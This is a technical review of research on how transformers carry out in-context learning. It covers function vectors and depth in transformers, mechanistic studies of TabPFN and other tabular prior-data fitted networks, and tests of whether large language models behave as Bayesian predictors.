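Transformers often need many layers to form a function vector, although the arithmetic may be simple. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples, which attention can compute in one step. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) explains the extra layers with a Bayesian theory that limits how much information the examples can share. It builds on *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026), which found that using function vectors requires attention and feed-forward blocks to interact over several layers.

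In the theory, each of $L$ layers computes $d$ numbers from every example $z_i$ and averages them over the $N$ examples:

$$\varphi_\ell=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g_\ell(z_i,\Phi_{\ell-1}),\qquad \Phi_\ell=(\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_\ell).$$

The function $g_\ell$ determines what layer $\ell$ measures, and $\Phi_\ell$ is the function vector accumulated so far. The query can use only the final $\Phi_L$, so all information about the task has to pass through $M=dL$ numbers, the communication budget. In a shallow network all $M$ measurements are fixed in advance, whereas in a deep network later measurements can depend on the results of earlier ones.

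The best choice at each layer minimizes the loss expected at the end. If $V_\ell$ is that expected loss, given the results so far and the best choices afterwards, then

$$V_\ell(\Phi_\ell)=\min_{g}\;\bigl\langle V_{\ell+1}(\Phi_\ell,\varphi)\bigr\rangle ,$$

where the average runs over the results $\varphi$ that the measurement $g$ could produce. Depth helps only if the results of one layer change the best choice for the next.

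Raj and Reddy consider linear regression with coefficients $w$ and standard Gaussian inputs, using measurements built from the product of an example's input and output. In the limit of very long contexts, the measurement at layer $\ell$ is $\varphi_\ell=A_\ell(w+\xi)$, where the matrix $A_\ell$ sets the directions of measurement and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$ in each coordinate. The noise is the same at every layer, so measuring a coordinate again adds no information.

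If the prior on $w$ is Gaussian with covariance $C_0$, the posterior covariance after all measurements is

$$C_0-C_0A^\top\bigl[A(C_0+\tau^2I)A^\top\bigr]^{-1}AC_0,$$

where $A$ stacks the rows of all the $A_\ell$. The measured values do not appear in this formula, so the remaining uncertainty depends only on which directions the network measures. Suppose three coefficients have prior variances of 4, 2 and 1, the noise variance is 1, and the budget is two numbers. The best plan is to measure the first two coefficients, which leaves a total variance of $0.8+0.67+1=2.47$ whatever the first measurement shows. One layer that pools two numbers therefore does as well as two layers that pool one each. In general, the best plan measures the $M$ directions in which the prior varies most, and depth gives no advantage.

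This result is consistent with the advantage of several layers on short contexts. The layers help there because they approximate an inverse, which is trivial in Raj and Reddy's limit of very long contexts.

### A prior that rewards depth

Raj and Reddy then constructed a prior for which the order of measurements matters. Each rule is a path down a binary tree. Every branching point has its own coefficient, and a rule has nonzero coefficients only at the points on its path. The sign of each coefficient shows which branch the path takes next. The rules for a two-level tree whose squared coefficients halve at each level are as follows.

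| Path | Top coefficient | Coefficient on the + side | Coefficient on the − side |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0 |
| +, − | 0.82 | −0.58 | 0 |
| −, + | −0.82 | 0 | 0.58 |
| −, − | −0.82 | 0 | −0.58 |

A two-layer network can measure the top coefficient first, then use its sign to choose which of the other two to measure. A one-layer network with the same budget has to choose both measurements in advance. It could measure the top coefficient and the sum of the other two divided by $\sqrt2$, which would identify every rule if there were no noise. But the second signal would be 0.41 instead of 0.58, with the same amount of noise.

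Combined measurements lose more signal further down the tree because each one covers twice as many coefficients as at the level above. Raj and Reddy's experiments used eight levels, which gives 255 coefficients and 256 rules, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the fifth level, the signal is 0.18 for a direct measurement and 0.044 for a combined one. Combined measurements become unreliable after about three levels and direct ones after five or six. The theory therefore predicts that deep networks will start to do better when the budget exceeds about three numbers.

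They tested this with three networks that pooled the same total of $M$ numbers.

| Network | Layers | Numbers pooled per layer | Feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $M$ | 1 | yes |
| B | 1 | $M$ | yes |
| C | 1 | $M$ | no |

With a Gaussian prior, all three networks had about the same loss. With the tree prior, network C matched the loss predicted for a layer that uses only the prior's covariance, and B matched the best fixed plan that Raj and Reddy found numerically. Network A did better than that plan but worse than the simple strategy of following the signs down the tree. Neither doubling the context to 1,024 examples nor enlarging the feed-forward blocks closed the gap.

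This comparison gives evidence about mechanism, unlike most comparisons of outputs. Bayes' rule alone sets the same target for all three networks, but under the budget the lowest achievable loss depends on whether later measurements can use earlier results. A's lower loss is therefore evidence that it measures adaptively, but Raj and Reddy searched only part of the space of possible fixed plans, and a better one might match A's loss.

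### Patching the keys

Raj and Reddy tested the routing by intervening on network A with eight layers. Each layer's feed-forward block computes the key matrix from the accumulated state, and the key matrix determines what attention will measure. They ran the network on a donor context from one rule and saved its key matrices. Then they ran it on a context from a target rule and, from a chosen layer onward, replaced its key matrices with the donor's. A network that always made the same measurements would show little or no change.

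The loss rose sharply when the donor's and target's paths separated near the top of the tree and the replacement began in an early layer. It barely changed when the paths separated late or the replacement began in a late layer. Replacing the keys with those from another context of the same rule did not cause a sharp rise either, so the disruption depends on the donor's rule. This matches the theory. If the paths separate at the first branch, the donor's keys direct every later measurement to coefficients that are zero for the target. Even an ideal decoder could then recover only the first branch, and its error would be about half that of ignoring the context.

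The experiment patched the key matrix, not the function vector. This makes little difference in network A because the keys depend on the context only through the accumulated state. A more direct test would reverse the sign of the first pooled number and check whether the second layer measures the coefficient on the other side of the tree.

The network's design also made the predicted mechanism easy to learn, because it preserves the original examples at every layer and gives the feed-forward blocks a dedicated route to the keys. Raj and Reddy repeated the experiments with conventional linear attention and found the same advantage of depth and a similar patching pattern. The patching is harder to interpret in that version because they replaced the keys of individual examples, which can contain the donor's outputs. The intervention may therefore bring in the donor's data as well as its routing.

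With softmax attention, the deep network again did better on the tree prior, but Raj and Reddy did not repeat the patching. Softmax also weakens the budget, because one head can retrieve a different number for each query. All these tests used synthetic regression with long contexts and a prior designed to reward adaptive measurement, so we don't yet know whether language models route information this way. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that early-to-middle layers build a subspace that later layers use for their predictions, and interventions confirmed its causal role. That fits the theory, but a network with a fixed plan could show the same progression.

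### A readable task that does not transfer

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, tested eight tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model, using five examples per prompt. From the fourth layer onward, a probe identified the task with 100 percent accuracy from the last token of the final example. But replacing the activation at that position with the average from another task never made the model switch tasks, at any layer. Replacing the activation at the first token of the query, where the probe's accuracy was at most 83 percent, also never made the model switch.

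Erasing the last example token left accuracy at 100 percent. The other four examples still showed the task, so the model did not need the information that the probe had found. Cheng and Zhang then replaced the activations at all of the examples' output tokens at once. At layer 8, this made the model switch from repeating a word to writing it in capitals 94 percent of the time, but the average switch rate over all 56 task pairs was only 16.7 percent. They infer that the model stores a template for the output format across the examples. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the method copies activations position by position, so transfer between formats of different lengths could fail because the tokens no longer line up.

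Cheng and Zhang's conclusion that task identity is "fundamentally distributed" seems to conflict with the results of Hendel and colleagues, who transferred tasks by replacing one activation. But Hendel and colleagues replaced the activation at the last token before the answer, a position Cheng and Zhang did not test.

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, compared token positions in Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. A linear probe could identify the task from activations throughout the context, but activations reliably transferred the task only from certain tokens, chiefly the colon just before an answer. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from that colon worked better when they came from prompts with more examples. On the other two, which involved counting, vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered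 less than half of the accuracy that the examples themselves gave. A single vector can therefore summarize the task in many cases, but some computations seem to need information from several positions.

Decoding can also fail where an intervention succeeds. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) added function vectors to six models on 12 tasks and tried to read the correct answer from each layer of the unmodified model, using the model's own output map. In 10 of the 72 model-task pairs, the vector induced the task although this method could not read the answer at any layer. A small nonlinear probe could read the answer in five of those pairs, and every decoder failed in the other five. Nadaf tried to decode the answer, whereas Cheng and Zhang tried to decode the task, but neither kind of decoding reliably predicted which interventions would work.

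## TabPFN: a network trained to approximate Bayesian prediction

TabPFN, the best-known prior-data fitted network, is a transformer that fills in a missing column of a table. For example, its context might be a few hundred patients with known diagnoses, and its query a new patient without one. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) trained the network once on synthetic tables, then applied it to real tables without changing its weights. They chose a training objective that rewards Bayesian prediction, so the open question is how the network approximates the Bayesian answer.

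### Specifying a prior with a program

The designer of a prior-data fitted network writes the prior as a program that generates datasets. Müller and colleagues describe such a program for a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The program first draws settings such as the length scale, which determines how quickly the functions vary. It then draws inputs and uses the process with those settings to draw outputs. After training on enough of these datasets, the network's predictions approximate an average over all plausible settings, although the network never receives the settings. According to *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, such networks approximate Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks orders of magnitude faster than standard approximation methods.

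A prior-data fitted network needs only samples, not the formula for the probability of the data given the hidden variables that standard methods usually need. TabPFN's prior can therefore be a program that generates tables. For each training table, the program draws a structural causal model, a random graph in which every node computes its value from other nodes using linear connections, an activation function and noise. The table's columns, including the one to predict, are the values at randomly chosen nodes.

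Müller and colleagues call it "unthinkable" to approximate the posterior for this prior with traditional methods, so researchers can't compare TabPFN's predictions with an exact posterior, as they could for bijections and hidden Markov models. Accuracy on real tables is no substitute, because those tables weren't drawn from the prior, and the Bayesian answer under the prior could be wrong for them. The accuracy is still impressive. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from Prior Labs, the company that develops the network, describes a version that handles up to a million rows, compared with about a thousand for the first version. It still trains only on synthetic data, and on a standard benchmark a single forward pass beats every competing model, including tuned ones.

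A prior-data fitted network can also be described without a prior. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) treats it as a predictor that is tuned in advance and never trained on the table at hand. Its variance vanishes if no single context row has much influence on the prediction, and its bias vanishes only if the prediction depends mainly on context rows close to the query. Nagler found that the transformer architecture used at the time guaranteed only the first condition. Researchers can check whether a trained network has learned to meet the second by measuring which rows its predictions depend on.

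### A late vote over the labels

TabPFNv2, released in 2025, gives every cell of a table its own token. Its 12 layers alternate between attention across rows and attention across columns. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined it on 49 classification datasets. A linear probe for the query's class had an average accuracy of 0.47 after layer 8, about the same as always guessing the most common class, and 0.78 after layer 9. Row attention also became much more selective at layer 9, with an average entropy of 1.76, compared with 3.13 in the first layer. This corresponds roughly to attending to 6 rows instead of 23.

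They then tested whether the attention weights at layer 9 could stand in for the rest of the network's output stage. Their rule gives class $c$ the probability

$$\hat p(c)=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i \alpha_i^{(h)}\,\mathbf 1[y_i=c],$$

where $\alpha_i^{(h)}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to context row $i$, and $H$ is 6. If a query gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to rows labeled sick, healthy and sick, the vote puts 0.7 on sick. The correlation between the vote and the network's predicted probabilities averaged 0.89. It was 0.93 for two-class problems and 0.80 for ten-class problems.

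Any set of class probabilities can be written as a weighted vote after the fact. If a class has probability 0.6 and three context rows belong to it, each row can be given a weight of 0.2. The result is still informative because Biloš and colleagues took the weights directly from one layer and fitted nothing. The vote's average accuracy was 0.804, compared with 0.854 for the network. The researchers allow a faithful rule a gap of at most 3 percentage points. The vote met this and their other criteria on 40 of the 49 datasets, but its average gap of 5 points exceeds the limit.

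They also replaced the layer-9 attention weights with equal ones, and accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49. The vote rule predicts this drop, because with equal weights each class receives its share of the context rows. Every query then gets the most common class, which gives an accuracy of 0.50. The network's accuracy therefore depends on query-specific attention at this layer. It also depends on other parts, since disabling the feed-forward part of any one block reduced accuracy to about 0.42. Biloš and colleagues caution that their rules are "not claims about internal computation".

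The intervention tests which rows the model attends to, but not what information it takes from them. Under the vote rule, each row contributes only its label, but a real attention layer could carry a richer summary of the row. Researchers could test this by changing the label information in one heavily attended row at layer 9 alone. If the vote rule is right, the prediction should shift by about that row's weight.

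The vote also does not explain how the network computes the weights. Distances between the raw inputs explained a median of 17 percent of the variation in layer-9 attention. Distances between the rows' representations after layer 8 explained 49 percent, and a fitted similarity function explained 61 percent. The network therefore determines which rows are similar mostly in the earlier layers.

The evidence is weaker for the regression version of TabPFNv2, where the vote is an attention-weighted average of the context outputs. This average tracked the predictions on nine of ten datasets, but setting the attention weights at layer 9 equal reduced the network's $R^2$ only from 0.789 to 0.585. A vote with equal weights predicts the same number for every query, so its $R^2$ would be about zero. Biloš and colleagues attribute the small drop to the regression network's attention already being spread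 over many rows. That explains why the intervention changes less, but not how the network still tells queries apart. Much of its information about the answer must reach the query through other layers.

### Other networks use other readouts

Biloš and colleagues applied the same tests to Mitra and TabICLv2, two other transformers trained on synthetic tables. For TabICLv2, the rule that worked best was a different one, which averages the final vectors of the context rows in each class and chooses the class whose average is closest to the query's vector. The table lists the accuracy of each network and of the two rules applied to its activations.

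| Network | Network's own accuracy | Attention vote | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.523 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.769 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.854 |

Interventions on attention showed a similar difference. Making the attention weights equal in any one of TabICLv2's 12 main blocks lowered accuracy by at most a few points on average, while doing so in all 12 lowered it by 29 points. The three networks are about equally accurate, but TabPFNv2 depends on one late attention layer and TabICLv2 does not. The networks differ in both synthetic training data and architecture, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference.

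Attacks designed for a particular readout separated the two models less clearly. Flipping the labels of the most central 15 percent of context rows should mislead a vote, and TabPFNv2 lost 3.7 points, but TabICLv2 also lost 3.3. Replacing each value with its rank should disturb the distances that class averages rely on, and TabICLv2 lost 10.1 points, but TabPFNv2 also lost 8.0. These attacks reveal real weaknesses but don't distinguish the two readouts.

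For classification, Prior Labs replaced the usual output layer in TabPFN-3 with an attention step that averages the context labels using this kind of formula. The vote is therefore known from the design and doesn't have to be inferred from experiments, but the similarity between rows still depends on everything the network computes before that step.

### How a vote relates to kernel and ridge prediction

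A vote weighted by similarity is a form of kernel smoothing. A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel smoother predicts

$$\hat y_\star=\sum_i \frac{k(x_\star,x_i)}{\sum_j k(x_\star,x_j)}\,y_i .$$

Softmax attention has this form, with the exponential of the scaled score as the kernel. Ridge regression in example space is also a weighted sum of the context outputs, but its weights are $a=(XX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}Xx_\star$. Putting a kernel in place of the dot products gives

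$$\hat y_\star=\sum_i a_i y_i,\qquad a=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_\star ,$$

where $K$ holds the similarities between context rows and $k_\star$ their similarities to the query. This is kernel ridge regression. It is also the exact Bayesian mean under a Gaussian process prior with that kernel and noise variance $\lambda$.

The running example shows what the inverse matrix changes. With inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, outputs 1 and 3, and $\lambda=1$, ridge regression predicts 3 for the query $(2,1)$. A softmax over the dot products, 2 and 3, gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73 and a prediction of 2.46. For the query $(2,2)$, the ridge weights are 0.4 and 1.2 and the prediction is 4. A softmax vote cannot reach 4, because its weights are positive and sum to one, so its prediction lies between the smallest and largest context outputs. This limit matters much less for classification, because class probabilities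 lie between 0 and 1.

The inverse also corrects for repeated information. Suppose the query lies halfway between two points, with one row labeled −1 at the first point and ten identical rows labeled +1 at the second. A noise-free Gaussian process whose kernel depends only on distance predicts 0, because ten copies of a row contain no more information than one. A vote with a fixed kernel predicts $(10-1)/11=0.82$.

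In TabPFNv2, however, the attention weight on a row can depend on the whole context, including duplicates of that row, because by layer 9 the rows have exchanged information through many rounds of attention. The weight is therefore not a fixed function of two rows, and the vote is compatible with both simple smoothing and an approximation to Gaussian process prediction. A direct test would be to copy one context row ten times and measure whether the total attention on the copies grows.

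### Looking for coefficients

A network can predict by voting without computing regression coefficients. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, looked for these coefficients in the activations of TabPFN v2, using data from linear rules $z=\alpha x+\beta y$. They first ran the network on many datasets with different coefficients and trained one probe on all the activations. The probe did poorly even on its training data. They then merged the datasets into one table and added a column that identified which pair of coefficients applied to each row. With this design, the probes recovered the coefficients accurately on held-out rows, and their accuracy improved sharply at layer 6.

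The added column makes the probes' success hard to interpret, because a probe could learn to recognize each coefficient pair by its marker and output the matching numbers. Gupta and colleagues excluded the marker's own token, but attention across columns can copy the marker's information to other tokens. They conclude that the probes probably relied on signatures of the individual datasets instead of decoding the coefficients. Leaving some coefficient pairs out of the probe's training data would test this, because a probe that only recognizes markers would fail on new pairs.

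The failure across datasets is also ambiguous. There, the probe's input concatenated the activations of all the rows, so the probe had to find the coefficients at fixed positions even though each position held a different random row in every dataset. Averaging over rows would have been a fairer test. Still, we would expect the same failure from a network that works with similarities between examples and never forms a coefficient vector.

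Probing worked better for quantities that belong to a single row. For the rule $z=a\cdot b+c$, a linear probe recovered the product $a\cdot b$ in the middle layers, and the signal faded as the network formed its answer. Another probe could read the final answer from layer 5, although the network's own output map could not until about layer 8. This fits the finding that the regression network stays fairly accurate without selective attention at layer 9.

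Probes with more hidden layers did worse, which Gupta and colleagues take as evidence of a linear encoding. The decline more likely reflects overfitting or harder training, since a probe with hidden layers can also represent a linear map. Comparing trained and untrained networks gives better evidence.

### Frequency, and a probe that works on an untrained network

In kernel prediction, the similarity function has to fit the data. Distant examples are informative if the outputs vary slowly with the input, but only very close ones are if the outputs vary quickly. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, therefore looked inside seven networks for the frequency of the context data. Frequency is a natural target because, by Bochner's theorem, any kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs corresponds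 to a distribution over frequencies. Four of the networks were released models, including TabPFN 2.5 and TabPFN-3. The researchers trained the other three themselves, two small networks on Gaussian process priors and a small version of TabPFN on data from decision trees.

They gave each network sine waves with random frequencies and phases, averaged the residual stream over the query positions, and trained a linear probe on the average to predict the frequency. The probe's $R^2$ was at least 0.95 in all seven networks. Unlike the coefficient probes, a single frequency probe worked across contexts.

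They also probed one of the Gaussian process networks before training. A probe with three hidden layers still recovered the frequency with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99, but the linear probe's $R^2$ was only 0.18, compared with 0.998 after training. Random weights preserve the information in the context, so a flexible probe can compute the frequency itself. Its score is therefore no evidence that training taught the network anything about frequency. The linear probe's improvement shows that training put the frequency in a form that a linear probe can recover. The doubt about flexible probes also applies to the two-layer probe that Akyürek and colleagues used to decode regression weights.

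Sharma and colleagues also trained a decoder that turns one network's activations into an explicit kernel. Its error rose about a hundredfold on activations from an untrained network. This control is weaker, because a decoder fitted to one network's activations would probably fail on any other network's. The same decoder trained directly on the raw data was about as accurate, so it can work out the kernel without the network.

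### Patching a few directions

Sharma and colleagues also patched activations to test whether the network uses the frequency it encodes. They used the following procedure in the network trained on decision trees.

1. Find the main directions along which the final block's activations vary across 500 sine waves, and rank them by their correlation with frequency.
2. Run the network on a target wave $A$ and a donor wave $B$ at the same inputs.
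3. Replace the target's activations along the top 16 of 192 directions with the donor's.
4. Measure how far the prediction moves toward the donor's, using

$$\text{effect}=1-\frac{\text{MSE}(\hat y_{\text{patched}},\hat y_B)}{\text{MSE}(\hat y_A,\hat y_B)} .$$

An effect of 1 means the patched prediction equals the donor's. The average effect was 0.68 for the 16 selected directions, 0.06 for 16 random directions and 0.01 for the 16 directions least correlated with frequency. The network clearly uses the selected directions.

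Whether the directions carry frequency is less clear. The donor and target waves also had different random phases, so if the patch transferred only frequency, the output would combine the donor's frequency with the target's phase. On average, such a wave is about as far from the donor's prediction as the unpatched output was, so the effect would be close to zero. An effect of 0.68 therefore means that the directions carry much of the donor's prediction itself, which is unsurprising in the last block before the output. To isolate frequency, researchers could check whether patching changes the output's frequency while preserving its phase.

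The random directions are also a lenient comparison. Sixteen random directions out of 192 contain about 8 percent of the variance on average, so high-variance directions would outperform them regardless of what those high-variance directions encode. Directions that vary as much as the selected ones but do not correlate with frequency would be a stricter control.

On real data, Sharma and colleagues patched TabPFN 2.5 halfway through its 24 blocks, using pairs of datasets with 5 to 499 features. They ranked directions by variance alone. In all but one pair, the top 64 of 192 directions transferred 85 to 95 percent of the effect of replacing the whole state. In the remaining pair, they transferred 59 percent. Random sets of 64 transferred between 6 and 35 percent. The result shows that a small set of directions carries information from the context, but it doesn't show what those directions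 encode, because real tables have no known frequency to test.

Researchers have not found a direction in TabPFN's activations that they can reuse across samples, as they can reuse function vectors in language models. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) computed a steering direction from one set of samples and added it to the activations for others, with almost no improvement. They suggest that TabPFN encodes a task in attention patterns that depend on the context, so there is no fixed task vector to inject. They call this finding preliminary because it comes from one synthetic task.

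They also replaced the whole residual stream at each layer and recovered the original prediction every time. The later layers receive all their input from the residual stream, so replacing all of it has to restore the prediction, however the network stores its information. The result is therefore not evidence for the highly distributed representation they infer from it.

### Frequency without a smooth prior

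For the network trained on decision trees, the training targets were step functions with sharp jumps, and the prior had no Gaussian process or periodic component. Yet a linear probe recovered the frequency of new sine waves with an average $R^2$ of 0.951, compared with 0.089 for the same networks with random weights. Sharma and colleagues hypothesize that any network that predicts from examples has to estimate how quickly the target varies, because this determines how far away an example can be and still be useful.

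This makes it risky to infer a mechanism from a prior. Someone who knew only that the network had trained on decision trees might expect it to search for splits, but the experiments do not test whether it does. Finding the frequency code might lead someone to conclude, wrongly, that the network had trained on smooth functions.

Some structure from the prior may still show up inside the network. TabPFN trains on data generated from causal graphs, and *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering* (2026) examined attention in TabPFN v2 on synthetic data with known graphs. In late layers, the label token's attention reliably distinguished the label's direct causes from other features. In the best layers, a randomly chosen direct cause received more attention than a randomly chosen other feature at least 89 percent of the time. But direct causes also tend to be good predictors,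 so a network trained without causal graphs might attend to them too. Training the same architecture on a prior without causal graphs would show whether the pattern comes from the prior or from the prediction task.

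## Large language models: Bayesian theory, the martingale test and copying

TabPFN's designers wrote its prior as a program, but a language model trains on text that people wrote for other reasons. A Bayesian account of a language model therefore has to identify a hidden variable in that text and explain why a prompt is evidence about it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that each document has a hidden concept, and that the examples in a prompt reveal a concept much as the opening of a document does.

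### Prompts as evidence about a concept

In their model, a program generates each document by first drawing a concept from a prior. The concept sets the transition table of a hidden Markov model, which produces the words. Under a biography concept, for example, a name leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a network has to infer the concept from the words so far. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" favors the biography concept, so the posterior predictive distribution puts high probability on "Polish".

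A prompt is an odd document, however. In a biography an occupation follows the nationality, but in the prompt another name does. Such joins are improbable under the right concept and can count in favor of a wrong one. The theorem of Xie and colleagues therefore requires the evidence inside each example to outweigh them. If the examples have $k$ tokens and come from the concept $\theta^*$, every other concept $\theta$ must satisfy

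$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\Vert\theta)\;>\;\varepsilon_{\text{start}}+\varepsilon_{\text{delim}} .$$

Each term on the left is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the example's $j$th token, given the tokens before it, and its distribution under $\theta$. The terms on the right bound the misleading evidence at the start of an example and at the separator between examples. If the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.2, ten examples typically multiply the odds of $\theta$ against $\theta^*$ by at most $e^{-3}$, about 0.05. Longer examples increase the left side but not the right.

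The theorem also assumes that the network fits the training distribution exactly, that the prompt's concept occurs in that distribution, and that no transition under this concept has zero probability. It concludes that the network's most probable answer becomes correct as the number of examples grows without limit. It does not cover the probabilities the network assigns to its answers, and the proof does not refer to layers, heads or any other part of a network.

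### The same learning in two architectures

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in total, generated from five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs on it, then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The table shows the results for 64 examples of 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 50 tokens.

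| Network | Weights | Loss on held-out documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% |

An LSTM has no attention, so it cannot have induction heads, form function vectors with attention heads or take gradient steps in attention layers. In-context learning on GINC therefore requires none of these mechanisms. The Bayesian explanation applies equally well to LSTMs and Transformers, so we cannot infer from it which mechanism either one uses.

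The table also shows that the training loss only loosely constrains behavior on prompts. The LSTM and the 12-layer transformer predict documents about equally well, but their accuracy on prompts differs by almost 15 points. Prompts are improbable under the training distribution, so errors on them barely affect the loss. The theorem therefore depends heavily on its assumption of an exact fit, since a network can come close to the Bayesian prediction on documents but not on prompts.

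Xie and colleagues found that in-context learning failed when they trained on a single concept or on random transitions that included every pair of tokens. It also failed on prompts from five concepts that were not in the training data. A memorizing predictor would fail in the same way. The researchers suggest that a language model could extend to some new concepts by learning general operations such as copying.

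Reordering the same four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percent. This need not be a departure from Bayesian inference, because the exact Bayesian prediction for text generated by a hidden Markov model can depend on order. The same issue arises in the best-known test of whether language models are Bayesian.

### The martingale property

Suppose someone has seen two heads and one tail from a coin of unknown bias. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is $(2+1)/(3+2)=0.6$. Now suppose that, instead of flipping the coin, they simulate the next flip from their own prediction. With probability 0.6 the simulation gives heads, and the prediction for the flip after it becomes $4/6$. With probability 0.4 it gives tails, and the prediction becomes $3/6$. The average is

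$$0.6\cdot\tfrac46+0.4\cdot\tfrac36=0.6 .$$

The prediction stays the same on average, because a simulated flip contains no information about the coin. A sequence whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. A predictor that moved to 0.8 after a simulated head and to 0.5 after a simulated tail would fail the test, because its average prediction would rise from 0.6 to 0.68.

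Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, state the property as follows. For observations $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and every $k>0$,

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n}).$$

Every exchangeable model satisfies this equation. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) explains that generating future observations from an exchangeable model amounts to Bayesian inference about its hidden parameter. Predictive Monte Carlo relies on the same idea.

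Falck and colleagues give the example of a headache drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company might use a language model to simulate the other 50 and then decide whether to continue. If the model's predictions drift as it generates patients, the decision depends partly on how many patients the model has simulated.

### What the test found

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a list of observations, let it generate more, and checked whether the generated values drifted. For comparison, they generated values the same way from a reference Bayesian model and computed a 95 percent interval.

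| Data | Observed | Simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly inside the interval, except GPT-4 at two of three biases |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Gaussian numbers with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Every model except GPT-3.5 departed clearly |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both departed |

Falck and colleagues also tested the models' uncertainty. They estimated the coin's bias from each simulated continuation and measured the spread of these estimates, which for a Bayesian model should shrink at a known rate as it sees more real flips. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. They conclude that their evidence falsifies the hypothesis that in-context learning in large language models is Bayesian.

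### What a failure rules out

A finite network can only approximate Bayesian inference, and small errors accumulate when it generates its own data. If each step has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is 22 percent over 25 steps and 63 percent over 100. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they kept most simulations short and removed outliers. The failures on 100 simulated coin flips are therefore weak evidence against approximate Bayesian inference. The failures on Gaussian numbers are stronger evidence because those simulations were half as long as the observed data.

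The choice of prior does little to explain the test results, because the martingale property holds for any prior over the bias of a fixed coin, and the reference intervals barely changed when the researchers used a different prior.

A more important case is a prior over other kinds of source. In the two-state hidden Markov model from the wind-tunnel discussion, the exact Bayesian probability of another A after one A is 0.644 for the next symbol and 0.615 for the one after that. These predictions are correct, but they fail the martingale test because they drift toward one half. A perfect Bayesian predictor for the documents of Xie and colleagues would generally fail it too, since those documents come from hidden Markov models.

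Any model that generates text one token at a time satisfies a weaker martingale property. The probability it gives a fixed event, such as "flip 60 is heads", stays the same on average as it simulates flips 51 to 59, because this holds for every joint distribution. Falck and colleagues' test also requires flip 60 to have the same probability of heads as flip 51. Their results count against the claim that these models treat the data as draws from one unchanging source, but they don't refute the claim that the models approximate the posterior predictive distribution of their training text, in which order nearly always matters. Still, after 50 flips of a real coin, a good reasoner would have learned that order doesn't matter.

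Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability and ask how much this increases log loss. They prove that a model's divergence from the Bayesian prediction, averaged over all orders of the same examples, equals the divergence of the order-averaged prediction plus a non-negative extra loss from using a single order. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6, and the model gives 0.5 for one order and 0.7 for the other. The averaged prediction is exactly right, and the order sensitivity adds about 0.03 bits of log loss per flip.

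They measured the divergence in Qwen2.5 models after 256 observations, mixing 1 percent of a uniform distribution into the predictions before scoring them. For binary sequences, it was 0.020 bits in the model with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits in the 14-billion-weight model. A predictor that assigned probability 0.58 to heads on a fair coin would have an error of 0.020 bits. That error is small for most uses but large for a predictor that estimates the probability by counting 256 flips.

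Chlon and colleagues also found that the predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies in the context, especially in short contexts. This is an easy test to pass, because raw frequencies give zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. They list add-one smoothing as another frequentist alternative, but it is the Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior. Their log-loss argument also applies to predictions about real observations, so it does not address the drift on simulated ones. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) takes a more practical approach to that problem by permuting the context and filtering out generated data that violate Bayesian behavior.

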